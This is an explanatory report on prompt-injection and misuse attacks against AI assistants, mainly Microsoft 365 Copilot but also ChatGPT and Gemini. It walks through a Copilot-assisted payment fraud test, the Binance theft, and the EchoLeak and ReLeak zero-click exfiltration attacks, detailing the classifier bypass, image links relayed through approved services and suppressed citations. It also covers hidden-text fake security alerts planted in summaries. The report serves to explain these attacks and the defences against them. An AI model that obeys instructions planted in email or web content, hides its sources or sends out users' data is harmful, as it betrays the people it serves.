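| Choose a target | Summarised the company's structure and current conversations | Picked the chief executive | Unusual questions in Copilot's records |
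| Phish the chief executive | Drafted an email in the employee's style, based on a real conversation between the two | Supplied the link and the server behind it | A link to an unfamiliar site |
| Take over the second account | Created the same rule there | Signed in with stolen credentials | A sign-in from a new place, and the same odd rule in two mailboxes |
| Find money | Listed invoices and pending transfers | Picked a payment awaiting final approval | Unusual questions in Copilot's records |
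| Redirect the payment | Drafted a request to the finance team in the chief executive's style | Supplied the new bank details | A change of bank details just before payment |
| Cover up | Found the emails about the fraud | Intercepted the finance team's replies and removed the evidence | A rule forwarding internal email to an outside address |

Barracuda identifies the mailbox rules, the link and suspicious account behaviour as signals, and says its products would have caught them. The other entries in the last column follow from what the testers did.

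The testers had to steal the chief executive's login without Copilot's help. The link in the email, supposedly to an invoice, went through an *adversary-in-the-middle* server, which sits between the victim and the real login page and relays everything between them. The victim signs in as usual, including any second step such as a code from a phone. The server keeps a copy of the *session token*, the piece of data a website gives a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. With the token, the testers could open the account without a code of their own.

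The test also shows how much more Copilot could do than in 2024. Bargury's team had extracted Copilot's standing instructions at the time, which described its actions as limited to the chat box, so LOLCopilot's script had to send the emails. Two years later, Copilot could change mailbox settings. Most of the testers' requests looked innocent, since busy executives do want summaries of their invoices and many people want help with a draft. But few honest employees have a reason to hide sign-in alerts, and Microsoft could have Copilot refuse that request or ask the user to sign in again first.

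The second email was harder to catch than the first. It contained no suspicious link, came from the chief executive's real mailbox and named a real transfer. Barracuda says it contained nothing for traditional email security to flag. A phone call would probably have stopped the fraud, but the finance team replied by email to confirm the change of account, and a forwarding rule sent the reply to the testers and hid it from the chief executive.

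Barracuda does not say whether the chief executive and the finance staff were real people who could have refused, but two details suggest that they were not. The forwarding address includes the name of a joke website from the American sitcom *The Office*, and the payment was for Lackawanna County, where the series is set. If Barracuda's staff played every part, the test is good evidence that Copilot would do what an intruder asked, but it does not show how often an executive would click or a finance team would pay.

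### The AI tool in the Binance theft

A much larger crime two months later involved an AI tool that belonged to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, suggested that an attacker had got in through an engineer's compromised laptop. The exchange's longer report of November 3 describes months of preparation. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the fullest account of it. In September a false recruiter approached a software engineer, whom Binance calls Engineer B. Near the end of a second interview, Engineer B was told to download a coding assignment containing malware and did so on a work computer.

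On October 20 the attacker used Engineer B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on Binance's *wallets*, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. One of these computers contained a token for installing software on the wallet systems. Nine days later the attacker signed in to the other computer, used the stolen token and started the theft.

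Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) names the tool or explains how it gave the attacker control of two more computers. The tool might have been able to run commands on colleagues' machines, it might have stored their passwords, or it might have sent them something they trusted. Only the last would be insider phishing. It's also unclear whether the attacker had to trick the tool or just used it as Engineer B could have. Binance says it has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the tool had access to more than it should have.

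Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new thing about the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, and says, "None of it required a model." He calls the theft the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

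Segal is probably right about the other steps, which are all old techniques. The tool was the only new part of the theft, but that doesn't make it a minor part, because it led the attacker from an engineer who was looking for another job to two who worked on the wallets. It is impossible to judge whether the attacker could have reached those two some other way until Binance explains what the tool did.

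### Could a patient intruder do all this by hand?

Both security companies concede part of this objection. Barracuda writes that its attack "is not fundamentally new" and that the assistant gave the intruder no new privileges. Zenity Labs lists the time saved on getting to know the victim as one of its method's advantages. An intruder with Kris's password could always have scrolled through the mailbox, found that Jane was waiting for a file, and written to her.

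Criminals also did much of this before assistants like Copilot existed. In 2018, some attackers in Ho and colleagues' study reassured doubtful recipients and deleted the traces.

The main reason to take Copilot seriously is therefore its speed. Bargury told Wired, in remarks that Thurrott quotes, that a hacker would spend days on the right email but could generate hundreds with Copilot "in a few minutes". Barracuda reports that Copilot summarised the chief executive's financial emails within seconds. Both claims are plausible, but neither company timed a person doing the same work by hand, so the time saved is an estimate, and both companies have products to sell.

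There is also no good evidence that Copilot's emails would fool more people than a careful human's. The closest evidence is Bethany and colleagues' university experiment, in which the apparent sender seemed to matter much more than whether GPT-4 or a professional had written the email. The experiment did not test emails that drew on a real mailbox, as LOLCopilot's do. Still, it suggests that an assistant helps an intruder more by quickly finding people who have reason to trust the account than by writing well.

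As a rough calculation, suppose an intruder has four hours before someone notices the break-in and needs half an hour to read up on each colleague and write a tailored email. That is enough time for eight emails, which should yield about 0.9 passwords if they succeed as often as the university's emails from a supposed supervisor, which got data from 10.9% of recipients. A generic notice to 500 colleagues would also yield about 0.9, with far less work, at the median rate of one newly compromised account per 542 people in Ho and colleagues' study. These figures help explain why attackers in 2018 seldom tailored their emails.

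If Copilot cut the work to two minutes per email, the intruder could send 120 emails in the same four hours. With ten close colleagues responding at 10.9%, the rate for emails from supervisors, and 110 others at 1%, the university's rate for an unknown colleague, the intruder would get about 2.2 passwords. That is more than double what the intruder could get by hand, but far fewer than "hundreds of emails" might suggest. The total would be 13 if all 120 recipients responded at the higher rate, but hardly anyone has that many close colleagues. The two studies counted success differently and the times are invented, so the figures show only the general pattern that speed helps until the intruder runs out of people who trust the account.

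For many frauds, whose passwords an attacker has matters more than how many. Barracuda's testers needed only one more account, the chief executive's. Copilot helped them there by finding a live conversation and a pending payment before anyone closed the account. Attackers can have little time to act. After an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded malware in June, Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, so the attackers learned little beyond who did what on the team. They then spent months on a second attempt, so saving an afternoon of reading would have made little difference to them.

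An intruder can also use AI without the victim's assistant, by copying the mailbox and giving it to another language model. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers already use AI to research and deceive their targets. An intruder who doesn't use Copilot may therefore use another AI system instead of reading the mail themselves.

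Copilot still has one advantage over such a system, because an intruder who uses it is harder to detect. Security software can detect the unusual traffic created by copying thousands of emails out of a company or repeatedly searching for words like "invoice". Barracuda points out that an intruder can avoid both by asking Copilot a question. Copilot reads the emails inside Microsoft's own service, under the employee's name, and the intruder receives a few paragraphs. A company that records only downloads and searches would miss this, so after a break-in its investigators also need the intruder's questions and Copilot's answers.

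## Data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, in EchoLeak and ReLeak

An outsider without a stolen account cannot question a company's Copilot directly. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could instead send an employee an email that made Copilot leak private data to the attacker's server the next time the employee asked it a suitable question. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak and disclosed it publicly on June 11, 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

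Bargury had already sent data out of Copilot through Bing searches in 2024, but only by guessing what an employee would ask. Aim Labs' EchoLeak attack needed less guesswork and also got past four safeguards, which Ravia (2025) describes one by one in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later case study of the attack that draws on Aim Labs' account.

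### An email addressed to a person

Microsoft used a classifier to screen the text that Copilot retrieved. The classifier, a program trained to detect indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection (XPIA), was meant to keep such text from reaching the language model.

Aim Labs' email got past the classifier because it was worded as a note to the employee. It contained a request to the recipient, as office email often does, and never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI. Copilot's model, then OpenAI's GPT-4, carried out the request. Reddy and Gujral write that the classifier would have flagged a cruder version that addressed Copilot by name.

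Ravia blames a shortage of training data. Good collections of real injections are scarce, and an injection can be on any subject and in any tone or language. More data would help, but legitimate email is also full of instructions, such as a manager's "send me the three biggest contracts by noon." A classifier that blocked every instruction would make Copilot useless for reading mail. The better clue in Aim Labs' email was its request to find the most sensitive information available and put it into a web address.

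### Links that the filter missed

The next safeguard filtered Copilot's answers. Copilot formats them in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to turn plain text into headings, links and pictures. Before the employee saw an answer, Microsoft's software removed links to outside websites and kept those to internal pages. This was a sensible precaution because a link can carry data in its address, as one carried the stolen key in PromptArmor's demonstration on Slack AI.

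However, Markdown has several ways to write a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one. Aim Labs had Copilot use another, and the answer appeared with a working link to an outside server, with private data in the link's address. At this point, the attack still required the employee to click the link.

The same gap could have let a phishing link through, but Aim Labs did not test this, because it wanted an attack that worked without the user clicking anything.

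### How a picture removes the click

A browser follows a link only when someone clicks it, but it loads pictures automatically. When an answer containing a picture appears on the screen, the browser requests the picture from its address, and the server there receives the whole request even if no picture exists. Aim Labs therefore had Copilot put the private data in a picture's address. The filter should have removed outside pictures as well as outside links, but it missed pictures written in the same alternative notation.

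Leaking data through pictures was a well-known trick by then. *GitHub Copilot Chat* (Willison, June 2024) listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and two other products that had leaked data this way. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* traces the trick back to Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft assistant. GitHub had fixed its product by refusing pictures from untrusted sites, and Microsoft had a similar protection in Copilot.

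### An approved site that passes requests on

That protection was a *content security policy*, a web page's list of the sites from which the browser may load pictures and other material. The list for Copilot's page had more than two dozen entries, nearly all for Microsoft services. It did not include Aim Labs' server, so the browser blocked the request for the picture.

The researchers then searched the list for a service that would make the request for them. The service had to do this on its own server, because a browser that expects a picture won't run code from the page it receives. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites and shared files, that could fetch outside material to embed in a page. But this worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service needed no invitation. Reddy and Gujral describe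 it as a preview service, which makes it similar to the link previews that leaked data from Slack.

With the Teams service, the data left in four steps:

1. Copilot's answer contained a picture whose address pointed to the Teams service. Inside that address was a second one, for the attacker's server, with the private data attached.
2. The employee's browser found Teams on the list and sent the request.
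3. The Teams service requested the second address.
4. The attacker's server recorded the request, including the data.

The browser followed the policy, since it contacted only an approved site. A content security policy controls which servers a browser contacts but not what those servers do next. Microsoft's list also approved whole groups of addresses, including every customer's SharePoint sites, and an attacker can be a customer. To keep data from leaving, Microsoft would have had to ensure that no service at any of those addresses would forward requests to outsiders.

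According to Reddy and Gujral, the picture would have looked to the employee like an ordinary broken image or link. The last stage of EchoLeak did not require persuading anyone, because it exploited an approved address, which the browser accepted.

### The missing citation

Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, so an employee might notice a strange email among them. Aim Labs included an instruction in its email that the "recipient" should never mention it, citing compliance, and Copilot left the email out of its sources.

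Citations had already proved unreliable in PromptArmor's and Bargury's demonstrations, and in EchoLeak the attacker could stop Copilot from citing the email at all. If the software had listed every passage it gave to the model, regardless of what the model wrote, the email would have appeared in the list. But the list would be long and mostly dull, and few employees would read it after every question.

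### Why the email covered many topics

None of this could begin until Copilot's search retrieved the email. Search by meaning usually relies on *embeddings*. A program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction, and passages with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*. For two lists of numbers a and b, it is

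cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where θ is the angle between the arrows. The result is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search turns the employee's question into an arrow as well and returns the passages closest to it. Microsoft had not published how Copilot's search worked, so Ravia assumed a system of this kind to explain the method.

The search software represents a short email on one subject as a single vector, and only questions with vectors close to it will retrieve the email. An attacker can improve the odds of retrieval by sending many emails on different subjects, or one long email that the software will split into passages, each with its own vector. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", and Aim Labs used the long email.

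The researchers first considered repeating the instructions with small changes to the spelling, such as stray characters. A language model can still read the altered text, but the text's embedding may be far from the original's. They tested this on OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 and found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall as low as 0.7. The model gave a higher score to two unrelated phrases, "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".

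The figure of 0.7 applies to OpenAI's embedding model, and Aim Labs did not know which model Copilot used. The researchers therefore could not choose altered copies that would spread out evenly. They used a simpler method for the actual attack, repeating their instructions under headings on everyday office subjects, including onboarding new employees, common HR questions and leaves of absence. Copilot then retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. Ravia does not give a success rate.

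The repetition helps because passages on different subjects match different questions. Suppose one passage matches 2% of an employee's questions. It then has about a 10% chance of turning up at least once in five unrelated questions. Twenty passages on subjects that don't overlap would match 40% of questions, raising that chance to about 92%. The real gain would be smaller, because office subjects overlap and the company's own documents compete for places in the results.

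The attack worked even if the email was never opened, so the email did not have to look convincing to anyone. A person who opened it would probably find it odd, because it repeated the same request under one heading after another.

### Scope violation

Ravia calls the central fault an *LLM (large language model) scope violation*. It happens when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context window without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the instructions came from an outsider's email, and the trusted data was all the other data available to Copilot.

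The term "scope violation" is narrower than "indirect prompt injection". It covers PromptArmor's theft of the API key, in which a stranger's post made Slack AI use a private message, but not Bargury's bank fraud, in which the attacker's email supplied the false account number and needed nothing private. Ravia argues that precise names lead to precise defences. For example, once programmers had singled out stack overflows, one kind of memory error, they could build a specific alarm that makes most such attacks impossible. Aim Labs had a commercial interest in the new category because it had developed a product to stop scope violations, but the distinction is still useful.

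Ravia compares the attack to a low-privilege program that uses a *suid binary*. On Unix and similar systems, a suid binary is a program that runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. One example is the command for changing a password, which runs with the administrator's rights because ordinary users can't edit the file that stores everyone's passwords. If the command has a flaw, a user may be able to use those rights for something else.

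The email's author could not open the employee's files, but Copilot could, and the email made Copilot use that access on the author's behalf. David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" describes the same problem.

Copilot had only the rights of the employee using it, unlike a suid program, which is dangerous because it has more rights than the person who runs it. Stricter permissions would have reduced the amount of data that could leak, but would not have prevented the attack.

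The comparison also makes the fault sound easier to fix than it is. A password command takes a few inputs in a fixed form, so its programmer can make it reject everything else. The command can also check which user started it. But Copilot's model receives the employee's question, the outsider's email and the company's files together, with labels that it does not reliably follow.

Forbidding Copilot to use private files whenever an outsider's email is in the context window would rule out a good deal of ordinary work. Suppose a customer emails Dana to ask for the current price list, and Dana tells Copilot to draft a reply. Copilot has to read the email, work out what the customer wants and find an internal document. EchoLeak involved much the same steps, except that here Dana asked for the reply, so the definition depends heavily on the words "without the user's explicit consent". Consent can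 be hard for software to determine. If the customer also asks what discount a competitor gets, Dana's instruction to draft a reply doesn't clearly cover looking that up.

### What an attacker could have taken

EchoLeak could leak anything in Copilot's context window, but not the whole mailbox. The window included the conversation so far, any emails, files and Teams messages that Copilot had fetched, and details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. What leaked therefore depended on what the employee had asked about, and could range from little more than a parental leave policy to details of a merger. Even routine material could help with a later fraud, since Barracuda's testers needed only a real conversation and a pending payment to write convincing emails.

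Aim Labs believed that neither administrators' settings nor changes in employees' behaviour could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral's version assumes that the email got past the company's spam filter and that the employee used Copilot at least occasionally. The first assumption is reasonable because the message had no attachment, but a filter might still have caught it because it was so long and repetitive.

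The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect an attack that was easy, needed no account and exposed a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft's is higher because it also includes effects beyond Copilot and some ability to alter data. Since two scores for the same flaw can differ this much, small gaps between the scores of different flaws mean little.

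Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs in April and finished them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. They write that Microsoft changed Copilot to remove embedded pictures and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They also mention reports of new options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations.

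Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said there had been no exploitation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed exploitation as "none" in the public record three days after the disclosure. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data, so it was better placed than its customers to look for signs of misuse.

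Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application, which is true only with qualifications. Earlier products had also leaked data through images without a click, but Ravia responds that those attacks required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or could take only very limited data. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was real-world only in that it worked on a product in everyday use, since only researchers are known to have used it.

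### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On December 3, 2026, the team disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in Simonovich (2026), *ReLeak*. As Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains, all three began as EchoLeak had. An outsider's email waited unread in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of them. The attacks differed in how the data got out:

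| Exit | Identifier | How the data left | Severity | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | CVE-2026-124115 | The browser loaded a picture, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server | No confirmed public score | November 15, 2026 |
| Generated files | CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's servers processed a file that Copilot had written, which contained a link with the data in it | No confirmed public score | November 11, 2026 |
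| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | Code that Copilot ran sent the data straight to an outside server | 8.6 | September 17, 2026 |

Like EchoLeak, ReLeak used an image to send data out, but it relayed the data through Bing. Bing's addresses were already on the list of approved sites that Aim Labs had published in 2025. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email") that another attack on Copilot, SearchLeak, had also sent data out through Bing but needed a click.

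In the second attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in its address. The file went to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's servers process new files in the background. In the team's tests, those servers sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A content security policy could not have prevented this, because it restricts browsers and no browser was involved.

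The delay would also have complicated an investigation. NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026), published on a Portuguese-language forensics site, advises investigators to match the incoming email, the employee's question to Copilot and the outgoing request. In this attack, the outgoing request came from Microsoft's servers after the conversation had ended, so the employee's computer would have had no trace of it.

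In the third attack, a Python program run by Copilot sent the data directly to an outside server, without a relay. Copilot can write and run such programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, and it runs them in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from everything else. Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that no network traffic entered or left these sandboxes, but the researchers got around the restriction. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its score rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected them.

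Microsoft received the reports between July 29 and August 20, 2026. It therefore took at most 50 days to fix the sandbox and at most 109 to fix the last flaw, which involved Bing, compared with about four months to fix EchoLeak. Microsoft again made the repairs on its own servers.

Cato AI Labs knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published its findings. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also reports no known exploitation. ReLeak is the researchers' name for three flaws that they found, tested and reported, but some headlines suggested that real attacks were under way. The one on Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

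### "Too little progress has been made"

The picture attack is the best evidence for the team's verdict, quoted by Faisal, on the time since EchoLeak. In 2025 Aim Labs showed that an approved Microsoft service could carry data out of Copilot, and published the whole list of approved services. SearchLeak then used Bing in the same way. Microsoft could have checked every service on the list for this behaviour after the first report, yet ReLeak got data out through Bing without a click.

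Other researchers kept finding flaws in Copilot. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed another injection flaw that could leak data. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists its severity score as 9.3, the same as EchoLeak's, and reports no known exploitation. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) and the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describe two more, disclosed on May 7, 2026. The public descriptions are too brief to show how closely these flaws resembled EchoLeak. In August 2026, Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of a data security company, described how it had escaped Copilot's code sandbox, starting with a malicious document.

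However, Copilot had more abilities to protect in 2026 than EchoLeak had exploited in 2025. Two of the routes ReLeak used to send data out depended on Copilot writing files and running code, so they are weak evidence of whether Microsoft had properly fixed the old routes. They suggest that Microsoft added these abilities without assuming that an attacker's email might control them. AIAIAI.FYI similarly advises software developers to treat retrieved email as untrusted.

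The researchers' methods had improved as well. Cato AI Labs used AI agents, directed by people, to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. A team that can make many more attempts can find more flaws even in a product that has become safer. Cato also sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the verdict.

The verdict is best supported on the underlying weakness, since in both years a stranger's email could give Copilot instructions and Microsoft's classifiers failed to stop the emails that the researchers had refined. It is less clear whether Copilot had become harder to attack overall, because successful attacks alone don't show how many failed. A better test would send Copilot the same large set of emails every year and count how many made it follow their instructions, whether or not any data leaked.

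## False security warnings inside Copilot's email summaries

EchoLeak and ReLeak took data without the employee noticing, but a stranger's email can also make Copilot mislead the employee. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the identity security company Permiso on March 12, 2026, describes a business email that ended with a paragraph addressed to Copilot. When the recipient asked for a summary, Copilot wrote a normal one and then added a "security alert" written by the attacker. The alert reported a sign-in from an unknown device and included a link, supposedly for securing the account, that led to a destination the attacker had chosen.

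In the Slack AI and EchoLeak attacks, the planted text had to match a question that someone might ask. In this attack, the employee selected the attacker's email and asked Copilot to summarize it, so the attacker only had to write an email that a busy person would rather not read in full.

### What the reader sees and what the model receives

Most office email uses HTML, the language of web pages. An HTML message contains words and instructions for displaying them, such as their size and colour. Outlook follows these instructions, but the software that prepares an email for a language model may ignore them and extract all the words. If a paragraph is in white letters on a white background, or in letters of size zero, the employee can't see it, but the model may still receive it.

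A researcher had used both tricks the year before on Gemini, Google's assistant. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the attack, which the researcher had submitted to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems. The hidden text imitated an instruction from an administrator. Gemini then ended its summary by warning that the reader's Gmail password had been compromised and giving a phone number to call. The email contained no link or attachment for a filter to examine. Similar attacks on Gemini had become public in 2024, and Google had already added protections against them.

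*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) lists other hiding places that Barracuda has identified, including HTML comments and zero-width characters. Whether any of this text reaches the model depends on how each program extracts and prepares the email. One of Barracuda's examples contained hidden text instructing an AI summariser to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. Attackers may write such instructions without knowing which assistant the recipient uses or whether the instructions will reach it.

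Software makers can strip out hidden text, but that would not end the problem. Someone who asks for a summary may never scroll to the bottom of a long email, so they could also miss a visible paragraph there.

### Three places to ask for a summary

Permiso tested its emails in three places where people use Copilot to summarise mail. The Summarize button in Outlook puts a short summary above the message. The Copilot pane in Outlook lets the user chat about the message. Copilot in Teams can also summarise email.

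The first email contained little more than a blunt order to end the answer with a film catchphrase. Copilot detected the order and refused to summarise the email. Permiso then surrounded the order with more of the text that a normal business email would contain, and the results diverged:

- The Summarize button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes one that included fragments of the planted text.
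- The Copilot pane usually ignored the planted text or refused to answer, but it obeyed in some instances, depending on the email program.
- Copilot in Teams was the most compliant. It wrote a normal summary and put the attacker's text at the end.

Permiso's tests show that each result was possible, but Permiso gives no success rates, so an employer can't tell whether Copilot in Teams followed the instructions nearly every time or only more often than the other two.

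Permiso compares the three to separate products with different guardrails but doesn't explain how they differed internally. Each may have prepared the email differently, so one may have kept a hidden paragraph that another removed. They may also have had different standing instructions and filters. The longer email probably helped the attack because a classifier that judges a message as a whole would be less likely to flag one suspicious paragraph among several innocent ones. Some of the variation may be chance, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time.

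Employees are unlikely to know about these differences. Permiso expects people to gradually favor whichever version of Copilot gives them an answer. Someone who gets a refusal in Outlook, especially one that doesn't explain that the email looked dangerous, might therefore try again in Teams, where the attack was more likely to work.

### Teams messages inside the link

In a further test, the planted text included an instruction for Copilot to look up the employee's last two Teams messages with a named colleague. The employee had asked only for a summary, but Copilot replied that it would search for the messages. Permiso reports cases in which recent internal material of this kind ended up in the attacker's URL. Aim Labs would call this a scope violation, like EchoLeak.

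The data would leave only if the employee clicked the link. Permiso says it confirmed this step "conceptually", which is weaker evidence than a recording of the messages arriving on a server. It also lists protections that might have stopped the data from leaving, including Microsoft's Safe Links service, which checks web addresses, and data loss prevention rules that some companies set up.

The alert could also use internal data to be more persuasive, for example by mentioning a real conversation. Permiso raises this possibility, but its demonstration put the data in the link, where few people would look.

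### Microsoft's fix

Permiso reported the flaw on January 23, 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, began releasing fixes by February 17, and told Permiso on March 11, 47 days after the report, that it had finished. Microsoft credited Andi Ahmeti of Permiso with the discovery and listed the flaw as CVE-2026-26133.

In the advisory reproduced in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), Microsoft largely accepts Permiso's description and warns that a malicious email could make Copilot present "authoritative-looking phishing messages" with links that leak data or lead to a harmful site. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important". Tenable's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, lower than Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak, which needed no click. CISA's record of the flaw, which GCVE (2026) also reproduces, listed exploitation as "none" on March 16.

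Customers had nothing to install after EchoLeak, but this time they had to update their apps. The advisory names 20 apps, all for phones and tablets except Outlook for Mac. Even if an employer had updated every office computer, employees who read email on old versions of the phone apps could still have been exposed.

The list includes Excel, Word and Power BI, a program for making charts. Few people summarise email in these apps, so the cause may have been partly in a component they shared for displaying Copilot's answers. That would fit Permiso's report that Microsoft traced part of the problem to how some apps displayed content and handled links. If the updates mainly changed that component, they may have made the links safer without making the model any better at ignoring a stranger's instructions.

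### The same weakness in ChatGPT

Two months later Ahmeti showed that the attack did not depend on email or on Microsoft. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on May 29, 2026, describes the attack on web page summaries in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Ahmeti added instructions to a project's description page on GitHub, opened the page in the Firefox browser and used a menu command to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the project accurately, then displayed a false notice, with a working link, that someone had added a new device to the account. The attack also worked with an ordinary web page that Permiso hosted. Permiso says Firefox was not at fault, because the browser only passed the page to ChatGPT.

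A malicious web page doesn't have to get past a company's spam filter as an email does, because an employee may open the page without anyone having sent it. ChatGPT also displayed pictures from the attacker's server, and loading them revealed the user's IP address, browser type and when they read the page. EchoLeak could take far more than this, but an attacker would still learn from these details that a particular target had read the page.

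In another version, the picture was a QR code. Scanning it moves the user to a phone, away from the protections on the office computer. There, the user can hover over a link to see its destination, and a password manager may not fill in a password on the wrong site.

OpenAI's bug-reporting programme first marked Permiso's report as not reproducible. Permiso sent fuller instructions the next day, and the programme then marked the report "Not Applicable" and later a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline records no fix before publication. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) says the technology news site The Register reproduced the attack on the day Permiso published it. Two days later, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded that OpenAI did not appear to have fixed it.

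The security company Radware had found a related attack that worked on both Copilot and ChatGPT. Radware told Microsoft on January 16, 2026, a week before Permiso's report on Copilot, and OpenAI on January 31. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes tests in which a shared document or an email contained instructions for the assistant to write a web page and offer it to the user as a file. In one test, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant replied that the answer was ready and linked to a file, which opened as an imitation shop with boxes for a password, a home address and credit card details. Anything the user typed went to Radware's server.

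This means the attacker has to guess much less about what the victim will ask. The attacker decides in advance which details the form should collect, and the assistant designs a page to suit the request. In a second version, the file contained personal details that the assistant had gathered from its memory or connected services, including when the user usually visited a café and came home. Opening the file was enough to send these details.

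OpenAI rejected Radware's report too. According to the reporting programme, OpenAI's position was that Radware had not shown how the attack differed from persuading a victim to process or open any malicious file. That is a reasonable objection to part of the attack, since the user had to download and open a file, and a shopping page that opens from the downloads folder ought to look odd. But the attacker's document contained only text. The assistant wrote the harmful file and recommended it, which OpenAI could prevent without changing users' habits.

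| Attack | Where the instructions were | What the user saw | Was it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, described by Figueroa | Email | A false password warning with a phone number | It still worked in July 2025, when Google was adding protections |
| Copilot, by Permiso | Email | A false security alert with a link | Yes, by March 11, 2026 |
| ChatGPT, by Permiso | Web page | A false account notice with a link or QR code | Apparently not by May 31, 2026 |
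| Copilot and ChatGPT, by Radware | Document or email | A link to a file that the assistant had written | It no longer worked on either when Radware tried again |

Assistants from three companies therefore had the same weakness. TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) reports that Google had seen no evidence of attackers using the Gemini method.

### Do people trust a summary more than the email behind it?

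Permiso mainly argues that an employee who would doubt a warning at the bottom of an email is more likely to believe it in Copilot's summary. Radware agrees and gives three reasons: the user started the conversation and is waiting for the answer, the answer can be tailored to the task, and phishing training teaches people to distrust unknown senders but not their own assistant. All three are plausible, but neither company tested them on users, and both sell security products.

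Employees also have reasons to doubt a false warning. They might notice that a warning about a strange sign-in seems out of place in the summary of a supplier's newsletter. In Outlook, the original email is on the same screen, so they can compare it with the summary.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, come closest to testing what people do when an assistant deceives them. They had 303 people carry out realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One of the nine scenarios used a working imitation of an email program. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% were confident they could spot risks from AI. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, which Li and colleagues attribute to the experts focusing on the agent's process at the expense of its content.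 They suggest that people who delegate a task to an agent ask whether it is done, whereas people reading an unexpected email ask whether it is safe.

These figures show that people often miss attacks made through an agent, but the reason may have little to do with trust. Li and colleagues give the example of a hijacked mail agent that steals data and then deletes the evidence, which even a suspicious user could miss. Copilot's false alert, by contrast, was on the screen, where users could question it. The figures also can't show how many of the same people would have believed the same lie in an ordinary email.

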